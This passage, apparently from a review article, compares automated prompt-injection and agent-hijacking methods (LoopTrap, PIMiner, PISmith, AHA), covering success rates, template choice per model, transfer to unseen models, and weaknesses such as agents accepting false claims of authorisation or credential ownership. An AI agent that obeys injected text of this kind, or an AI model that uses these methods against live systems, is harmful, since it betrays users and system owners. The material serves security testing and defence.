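Xu and colleagues don't explain these results, and no simple assumption about the agents reconciles them. If an agent always reacted to a template in the same way, the flat line for the best template would make sense. But rotation would then stop improving after ten episodes, when it had used every template, and the developers describe nearly linear growth up to the twentieth. If agents vary from run to run, a repeated template should keep succeeding on new tasks, which doesn't fit the flat line. In one of the developers' examples, static attacks succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, a rate at which 20 attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the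 time.

The most likely explanation is that the template figures are average success rates per episode. This would explain why random choice and rotation scored almost the same and why the best template's line is flat, but not the reported growth under rotation. LoopTrap's figure is cumulative, rising from 79% after five episodes to 86.3% by the sixteenth. If the template figures are averages, the comparison is between one episode with a template and 20 with LoopTrap, and the 10-point gain from adaptation could be much too high. The 4.6-point gain from the profile is more reliable, because both versions of LoopTrap accumulated successes over the same number of episodes.

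The templates also lengthened the agents' runs less in this comparison than in the earlier study, although both used the same tasks, models and agent framework. The table gives the step amplification for both.

| Model | Best template in the study | Best template in the comparison | Full LoopTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.57× | 2.97× | 3.73× |
| Grok-4 | 4.37× | 3.47× | 4.07× |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.13× | 3.27× | 3.87× |
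| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 2.80× | 1.98× | 3.34× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.74× | 2.39× | 2.49× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.45× | 2.57× | 4.22× |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2.34× | 2.37× | 4.31× |
| GLM-5 | 1.72× | 1.89× | 2.61× |

By the study's figures, the best template beat LoopTrap on four of the eight models. LoopTrap's average lead shrinks from 0.96× to 0.43×, and LoopTrap does worse than the templates without its profile of the target.

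The success rates also conflict with the study. On GPT-4o, the best template's amplification averaged 4.57×, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across tasks. At most about 4% of tasks can therefore have averaged less than 2×, so the template should have succeeded on nearly every task, but its reported success rate is 75.4%. The static texts may have differed between the two experiments, though Xu and colleagues don't mention a change.

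### PIMiner against templates, searches and trained attackers

Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner with a wider range of attackers on three small OpenAI models. They ran PIMiner on 30 cases from each of two benchmarks and copied every other figure from the PISmith paper by Yin and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Attempts counted | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
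| InjecAgent | Stronger template | 1 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | PAIR | 1 | 24% | 32% | 1% |
| InjecAgent | TAP | 1 | 40% | 54% | 8% |
| InjecAgent | Search with preset strategies | 1 | 38% | 65% | 18% |
| InjecAgent | Plain GRPO | 10 | 60% | 75% | 24% |
| InjecAgent | RL-Hammer | 10 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| InjecAgent | PISmith | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecAgent | PIMiner | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
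| AgentDojo | Best of six templates | 1 | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| AgentDojo | PISmith | 10 | 78% | 81% | 38% |
| AgentDojo | PIMiner | 10 | 73% | 63% | 53% |

PIMiner had two advantages over the templates and searches besides its memory. It succeeded on a case if any of ten attempts worked, while the templates and searches had only one finished attack per case, although a search could query the target while developing it. PIMiner also used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its attacks. The trained attackers all started from Qwen3-4B, a far weaker model, so PIMiner's equal scores on InjecAgent don't show that its method is as good as training.

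Yin and colleagues also report first-attempt results for PISmith, which allow a fairer comparison with templates. On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded on the first attempt in 62% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 64% against GPT-4.1-nano and 24% against GPT-5-nano. With one attempt each, it led the best template by 22 to 44 points. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, PISmith averaged 87% on the first attempt, while a combination of templates averaged 7% and the best search method averaged 21%. Extra attempts during the test can't explain these gaps. However, PISmith had already sent many training queries to each target, and the comparison doesn't separate what it learned about that target from what it learned about injections in general.

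Wang and colleagues conclude that PIMiner outperformed PISmith on GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo, but the difference could be due to chance. PIMiner succeeded in 16 of 30 cases (53%), with a 95% interval of about 36% to 70%, which includes PISmith's 38%. The result on GPT-4.1-nano is clearer and favours PISmith, whose 81% is above the interval for PIMiner's 19 successes. GPT-5-nano was also the only one of the three models PIMiner had trained against, and PISmith reached 75% on it after broader training.

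The best evidence that PIMiner's memory helps is the 18 to 20 points it added on IPI Arena, where the attacker model and the number of attempts stayed the same. On InjecAgent, PIMiner led PAIR by 68 to 99 points. The benchmarks differ, but much of that larger lead probably comes from PIMiner's stronger attacker model and extra attempts.

The library also helped a weaker attacker. Wang and colleagues gave PAIR three strategies from the library for each case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target. Success on IPI Arena rose from 3 to 11 of the 21 test scenarios (14% to 52%), with ten rounds in both conditions. PIMiner had not attacked GPT-4o-mini when it built the library, so the gain came from general knowledge about injections and not from a profile of the target.

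### One template for all targets or one for each

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares using one template for all targets with choosing a template for each, a comparison missing from LoopTrap's tests. The paper is mainly about systems that send each request to one of several models, but one experiment tests attacks hidden in agent skills, the instruction files an agent loads to learn a task. The experiment used 1,342 recorded runs from a public collection, in which five undefended models faced up to six fixed attack texts designed to steal data. Nobody wrote or revised an attack during the experiment, so any gain comes from the choice of template.

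The runs were split in half at random 200 times. Each time, one half was used to choose templates and the other to measure success.

| How the attacker chose the template | Average success |
|---|---|
| The same static template throughout | 70.3% |
| One template for all five models, chosen from past results | 70.2% |
| A template for each model, chosen from past results | 80.6% |

Choosing the best single template for all five models gained nothing because the static template was already the most successful in the collection. A tester who started with a weaker template would have gained from this choice too. Choosing a template for each model raised the success rate by 10.4 points, or about 15% of the original rate. LoopTrap found a similar gain for a different kind of attack, where the best template for each model produced 16% more steps than the best shared one.

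Most of the average gain, 8.4 of 10.4 points, came from gpt-5.4-mini, where attack success rose from 53.9% to 95.7%. Success rose from 50.4% to 62.9% on gpt-5.4 and fell from 59.5% to 57.0% on gpt-4o. For the other two models, the attacker kept the static template, which already succeeded about 94% of the time on average. Without gpt-5.4-mini, the average gain would have been 2.5 points.

Even this gain may not come from the templates. They weren't spread evenly across the settings of the recorded runs, such as whether the agent worked in a sandbox, so a template could look better because it had more runs in an easy setting. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared only runs with the same position in the sequence of repeats, the gain fell to 3.75 points. When they also matched the sandbox setting, it fell to 1.31 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 8.2.

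They don't present 1.31 points as the corrected answer, because pairing runs by their position in the sequence is arbitrary. They also matched runs by full configuration, and the change in success then depended on how much weight they gave to small groups of runs with extreme results. The experiment shows that the best template can differ between models, but the average benefit of choosing a template for each model remains uncertain.

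The test also favoured the attacker because the scoring runs repeated the same attacks in the same situations, so a template that suited a model in one half of the data faced no new tasks in the other. The attacker also had far more information than a short profile provides, with an average of more than 130 earlier runs per model compared with LoopTrap's eight.

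## Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Choosing a template from more than 130 earlier runs works only on a model that somebody has already attacked that often. For a newly released model, the tester has to gather evidence from scratch or rely on what worked elsewhere. Transfer means success against a target that played no part in developing the attack. Four different things can carry over:

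- An exact text, which the tester sends to the new model unchanged.
- A strategy, from which an attacker model writes new text for each case.
- A trained attacker, whose weights hold what it learned from other models.
- A profiling procedure, which the tester runs again on each new model. Only the probes and the scoring rule carry over, and the scores are new each time.

Small mismatches with the target can greatly weaken an attack that reuses an exact text. AgentDojo's default template lost about half of its success against GPT-4o when it addressed that model by another model's name. Trained attacker models have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues describe the transfer of earlier ones, such as RL-Hammer, as limited. Wallace and colleagues report successes against every model that GPT-Red trained against, but it succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, a later model that had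 trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Most of the newer evidence is about the transfer of attack strategies rather than exact texts.

### What transfer saves

Suppose building an attacker costs *B*, testing one target with it costs *C*, and a company has *m* targets. If each attacker works only on the model it was built for, the company pays *m*(*B* + *C*). If one attacker transfers to all the targets, the company pays *B* + *mC*. The difference is (*m* − 1)*B*, so it grows by *B* with each new model or version.

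Training PIMiner cost $20 in target queries. Wang and colleagues estimate that PIMiner's own models would cost about $127 more without a subscription, nearly all of it for the attacker. The total is no real saving over the cost of target queries for reinforcement learning, although that cost excludes the computing needed to update the attacker. PIMiner saves money because it is trained only once. Testing a new model on both of PIMiner's benchmarks takes at most 510 runs of the target (51 cases with ten attempts each), while training a new attacker by reinforcement learning takes around 10,000 queries.

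New versions also arrive quickly. When the PIMiner paper appeared in August 2026, its most resistant target was Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker ran on Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had already published the documentation for Opus 4.8 in May.

### PIMiner on new targets

PIMiner built its library by attacking GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so results on those four models can't show transfer to new ones. The table gives its success within ten attempts on the other five models in the main test, with Sonnet 4.5 for comparison.

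| Target | Used in training | IPI Arena | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | No more than 81.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't read images, so its test left out the cases that contain them.

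PIMiner did better on four of the five new models than on Sonnet 4.5, which it had practised on. The new models may be easier to attack, so this doesn't show that the library transferred well. Wang and colleagues note that their ranking of the models broadly matches the one from the human contest behind IPI Arena. They don't compare a library that includes experience of a target with one that lacks it, so the loss from moving to a new model is unknown.

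The memory ablation is better evidence because all four of its targets (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1) were new to PIMiner. Only part of the 18-to-20-point gain comes from transfer, since the shared notes come from the test itself. The library also helped without these notes, though by less, so some knowledge carried over.

Wang and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.5 out of the ablation because attacks on it succeeded too rarely to compare designs. The average gain from memory therefore covers only models that PIMiner can already break. If memory made no difference on Opus 4.5, including that model would lower the average gain to between 14 and 16 points.

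PIMiner succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only one of 21 cases on IPI Arena and one of 30 on AgentDojo. It had trained on two other Claude models of the same generation, so training on related models doesn't guarantee success against an unseen one.

Wang and colleagues also tried the library in PAIR with six attacker models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report improvements across the group. A readable library can therefore be used with different attackers as well as different targets, which isn't possible with a trained attacker's weights.

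It is less clear that the library works on new kinds of task. The ablation used IPI Arena, and the library already contained examples from 20 other IPI Arena scenarios. PIMiner broke every InjecAgent case it tried, though it hadn't trained on that benchmark and two of the three targets were new to it. But PIMiner did not test a version without the library on InjecAgent, and a strong attacker model with ten attempts might have done as well without it. Two of the library's strategy files also have a narrow basis, each citing a confirmed success on only one model, in one coding case.

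### Storing the reason an attack worked

In *Agent Hacks Agent* (July 2026), Mao, Zheng and Wang try to make transfer more reliable by storing explanations that an experiment can refute. They argue that a successful attack is weak evidence by itself, because it may have depended on an oddity in the benchmark, a tool's temporary state or a mistake by the judge. Their system, AHA, therefore collects "vulnerability concepts". Each concept records the suspected weakness, the condition it needs, a general recipe, a prediction about where else it should work, and a falsifier (an observation that would prove the explanation wrong).

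In one concept, for example, the agent accepts a claim that a login credential belongs to the user. The condition is that the agent cannot independently check who owns it, and the falsifier is that the agent questions the ownership or asks for confirmation before acting. AHA confirmed this concept eight times, across five categories of harm, and never refuted it.

AHA discovers concepts in rounds:

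1. One agent states a hypothesis and its falsifier before anybody writes an attack.
2. A second agent writes an attack that tests the hypothesis on one case.
3. The system runs the attack on the target in an isolated environment.
4. A third agent compares the record of the run with the falsifier and marks the hypothesis confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. If the attack succeeds for some other reason, that doesn't count as confirmation.
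5. Every ten rounds, a critic with no memory of the search checks for repeated attacks and for successes that only exploit the judge.

A concept enters the permanent collection if it satisfies

$$n_{\text{conf}}\ge 3\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n_{\text{conf}}}{n_{\text{conf}}+n_{\text{fals}}}\ge 0.6$$

where *n*_conf and *n*_fals count the confirmations and falsifications. At least one confirmed run must also be a successful attack according to the judge. The 117 concepts that qualified had 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications between them. This high ratio is partly a product of the rule, which keeps out concepts that fail often, and a language model decides what counts as a confirmation.

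Mao and colleagues tested AHA on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, but ran models from three other companies inside them: MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used three benchmarks. AgentHazard sends harmful requests directly over several messages, AgentDyn uses indirect injection, and DTap includes both. Each of the 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark has its own collection of concepts.

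### The test with one attempt

After the search, Mao and colleagues froze each collection of concepts. For every new case, a language model chose one concept and wrote one attack, without retries or feedback. The concepts succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average. The strongest competing method, AutoRISE, searches for programs that generate attacks. Its frozen program succeeded in 32.8%.

Allowing only one attempt rules out persistence as an explanation for success, which many comparisons in this field do not do. But AHA also benefited from a stronger model. Two of its competitors used Qwen-3.7-Max to generate attacks during the search, because the models AHA used refused their prompts. When AHA used Qwen too, its success rate on AgentHazard against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code fell from 85.6% to 70.0%, the same as the better of those two competitors. It still led on the other two benchmarks,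 but by only three points on DTap.

The attack texts published with the benchmarks are fixed for each case and not adapted to the target, yet they succeeded in 37.0% of cases on average, more than any competing search method. AHA's lead over them is 10 points, compared with 14 over the search methods. On DTap, the published texts did slightly better than AHA with both agents.

The falsifier seems to matter a great deal for success on new cases. Removing it lowered the average from 47.0% to 33.6%, while removing the critic lowered it to 41.2%. On MiniMax-M2.7 in Claude Code, removing the falsifier barely changed AgentHazard success during the search (74.0% and 73.2%) but cut success on new cases from 75.6% to 56.7%.

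These figures don't yet show transfer to new models, because each collection was tested on new cases but with the same model, agent and benchmark used to produce it.

### Moving concepts between models and benchmarks

Mao and colleagues tested transfer between models on AgentHazard's 90 held-out cases, with Claude Code as the agent:

| Source of the attack | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
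|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the same model | 75.6% | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Concepts from MiniMax-M2.7 | – | 43.3% | 62.2% |
| Concepts from Kimi-K2.6 | 73.3% | – | 70.0% |
| Concepts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.7% | 71.1% | – |
| The benchmark's published texts | 68.9% | 62.2% | 64.4% |

Concepts borrowed from another model succeeded in 67.8% of cases on average, about 88% of the 77.4% rate for concepts from the target itself. The published fixed texts succeeded in 65.2%, so borrowed concepts did less than three points better, a difference that could be due to chance. Using concepts from the target itself added almost ten more points.

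Transfer depended on the source model more than the average suggests. DeepSeek's concepts worked at least as well on the other two models as those models' own concepts did. MiniMax's concepts lost 23 to 28 points, although MiniMax had the largest collection, with 16 concepts compared with DeepSeek's 12 and Kimi's four. The published results include nothing that a tester could have used to choose the best collection beforehand.

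Moving to another benchmark was harder. The next table averages the three models, again in Claude Code, and combines DTap's direct and indirect cases.

| Concepts from | Tested on | Borrowed concepts | Concepts from the tested benchmark | Published texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | DTap | 38.4% | 47.6% | 48.6% |
| AgentDyn | DTap | 42.2% | 47.6% | 48.6% |
| DTap | AgentHazard | 53.7% | 77.4% | 65.2% |
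| DTap | AgentDyn | 7.7% | 25.0% | 10.7% |

Borrowed concepts did worse than the published texts in all four comparisons. The published texts were hard to beat because their creators prepared them for those exact cases, while AHA had one attempt to write a new text. Even so, a tester who already had the published texts would have gained little from concepts developed on a different benchmark.

The concepts themselves show the same pattern. Mao and colleagues sorted them into eight families and measured how far the families in two collections, *A* and *B*, overlap:

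$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap is 1 if both collections contain the same families and 0 if they share none. It averaged 0.50 for different models in the same agent and benchmark, but only 0.28 for different benchmarks. One family, false claims of authorisation, appeared in at least 15 of the 18 collections.

Mao and colleagues also say that each model has its own secondary pattern of weaknesses, which remains when the agent changes. The overlap figures give this little support. The same model in two different agents had an average overlap of 0.51, almost the same as for two different models in one agent. If each model had a distinctive pattern, the first figure should have been clearly higher. The comparison is confounded, because AHA also searched with a different model in each agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

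### LoopTrap and unseen agents

Xu and colleagues claim that the behavioural patterns behind LoopTrap transfer and can guide attacks on previously untested agents and tasks. LoopTrap is well suited to new models in principle, since a profile takes only eight runs and they kept all other settings the same for every model. But they didn't test the claim. LoopTrap's main evaluation uses the same eight models and 60 tasks as the study they derived the four dimensions from.

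The LoopTrap paper says that the skill library helps transfer successful attacks to new agents, but it reports no experiment in which a library built on one model attacks another. The tests in LangGraph and LangChain, described in the appendices, changed only the software around the model. The experiments also used only 60 of the 165 GAIA tasks that had been sorted into categories, and the other 105 could have served as held-out tests.

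The study allows a rough test of how well strategies transfer. If a tester finds the best of the ten templates on one model and uses it on the other seven, the step amplification is 2.52×, averaged over all eight starting models. A template picked at random gives 2.33×, and the best template for each target gives 3.14×, so less than a quarter of the benefit of choosing well carries over. The strategy that worked best on GPT-4o, at 4.57×, gave only 1.11× on Kimi-K2-Thinking.

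If the study's figures are sound, this is a good argument for measuring each new model separately. It doesn't show that LoopTrap's eight runs are enough to measure a model, and LoopTrap's profile of GPT-4o suggests they may not be.

### What a failed transfer can mean

When an attack that worked on one model fails on another, the new model may lack the weakness, or it may have the same weakness but need a different text to expose it. Kimi-K2.6 is an example of the second case. MiniMax's concepts broke it in 43.3% of cases, and a tester with no other evidence might have called it fairly robust. Kimi's own concepts and DeepSeek's each broke it in 71.1% of cases, so the lower figure was due to MiniMax's concepts rather than Kimi's robustness.

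An attack can also fail before it reaches the weakness it targets. Mao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes never retrieved the planted text. In Codex, MiniMax and DeepSeek often misspelled the names of DTap's tools, and Codex rejected the calls. When MiniMax moved from Claude Code to Codex, average attack success across DTap's categories of indirect attack fell from 39.1% to 16.7%. Kimi didn't have this problem, and average attack success against it rose from 32.0% to 44.6% with the same move. MiniMax's fall was probably due to broken tool calls at least as much as to resistance.

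DTap's judges check whether a database has changed. When agents kept their ordinary tools, they tended to work through the command line or ask the user a question, which left the database unchanged and looked to the judges like a refusal. Mao and colleagues removed those tools so that a failure would be more informative.

AHA's falsifiers help distinguish between these explanations during the search. A crash or a run that goes off course counts as inconclusive, and only the observation named in advance counts against the hypothesis. The final test records only whether each attack succeeded, so it does not distinguish between causes of failure.

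PIMiner's failure on Claude Opus 4.5 is more likely to reflect real resistance. PIMiner doesn't depend on its library and could adapt to the model during the test, so a poorly matched library alone wouldn't explain the failure. But Wang and colleagues never trained PIMiner on Opus 4.5, so their result doesn't show how well Opus 4.5 would resist an attacker with experience of it.

Developers face the same ambiguity after a repair. Mao and colleagues used the conditions recorded in AHA's concepts to design patches, such as requiring separate authorisation before an agent changes anyone's access. When they replayed the same AgentHazard attacks with all the patches in place, the average success rate fell from 76.1% to 35.0%. The best general defence they tried, screening each message with the safety classifier Llama Guard, reduced it to 49.4%. The patches stopped many of the original attacks,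 but it is uncertain whether they closed the weaknesses, because nobody rewrote the attacks to get around them. The difference can be large, as with MetaSecAlign, which resisted a fixed template but not a search.

### Transfer for attackers

Transfer can save money for criminals as well as testers. It is especially useful to an attacker who can't query the target freely, because they can develop a strategy on a model they control and then need only a few attempts on the target. A readable library of strategies is also easier to share than a trained attacker model, because the recipient needs no special hardware and can use it with almost any language model.

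Before submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues shared their strategies, profiling method, framework and suggested defences with the developers of every proprietary model and agent framework they tested. Their experiments used simulated tools and no outside services. They released the source code, the probes and the library of attack templates under a policy that forbids use on live systems without the owner's permission.

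The release also limits the number of steps in each trial, which the developers say makes it unsuitable as a ready-made attack tool. This is a weak safeguard, since anyone with the source code can remove the limit. The developers' main argument for publishing is that well-resourced attackers could work out the methods from earlier papers, while defenders gain a shared way to measure the problem. That is plausible for well-resourced attackers, but the argument doesn't cover people with few resources, whom a finished tool helps more.

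Wang and colleagues make a similar case for PIMiner, saying that its strategies build on published techniques and that its examples come from benchmark cases, not real systems. They published their code and ask others to use it only for controlled testing. In their ethics statement, they mention reporting the findings to the research community but not warning the affected companies in advance. The appendix includes successful attacks and describes how the strategies work and which models they suit, so a reader could reuse some of this knowledge without running the system.

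Mao and colleagues made AHA's code public, including tools for adding new test scenarios. They intend it for safety teams that want to examine a weakness, repair it and run the same check after each update. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. This makes misuse by outsiders less likely but prevents independent researchers from testing how well GPT-Red works on other companies' models.
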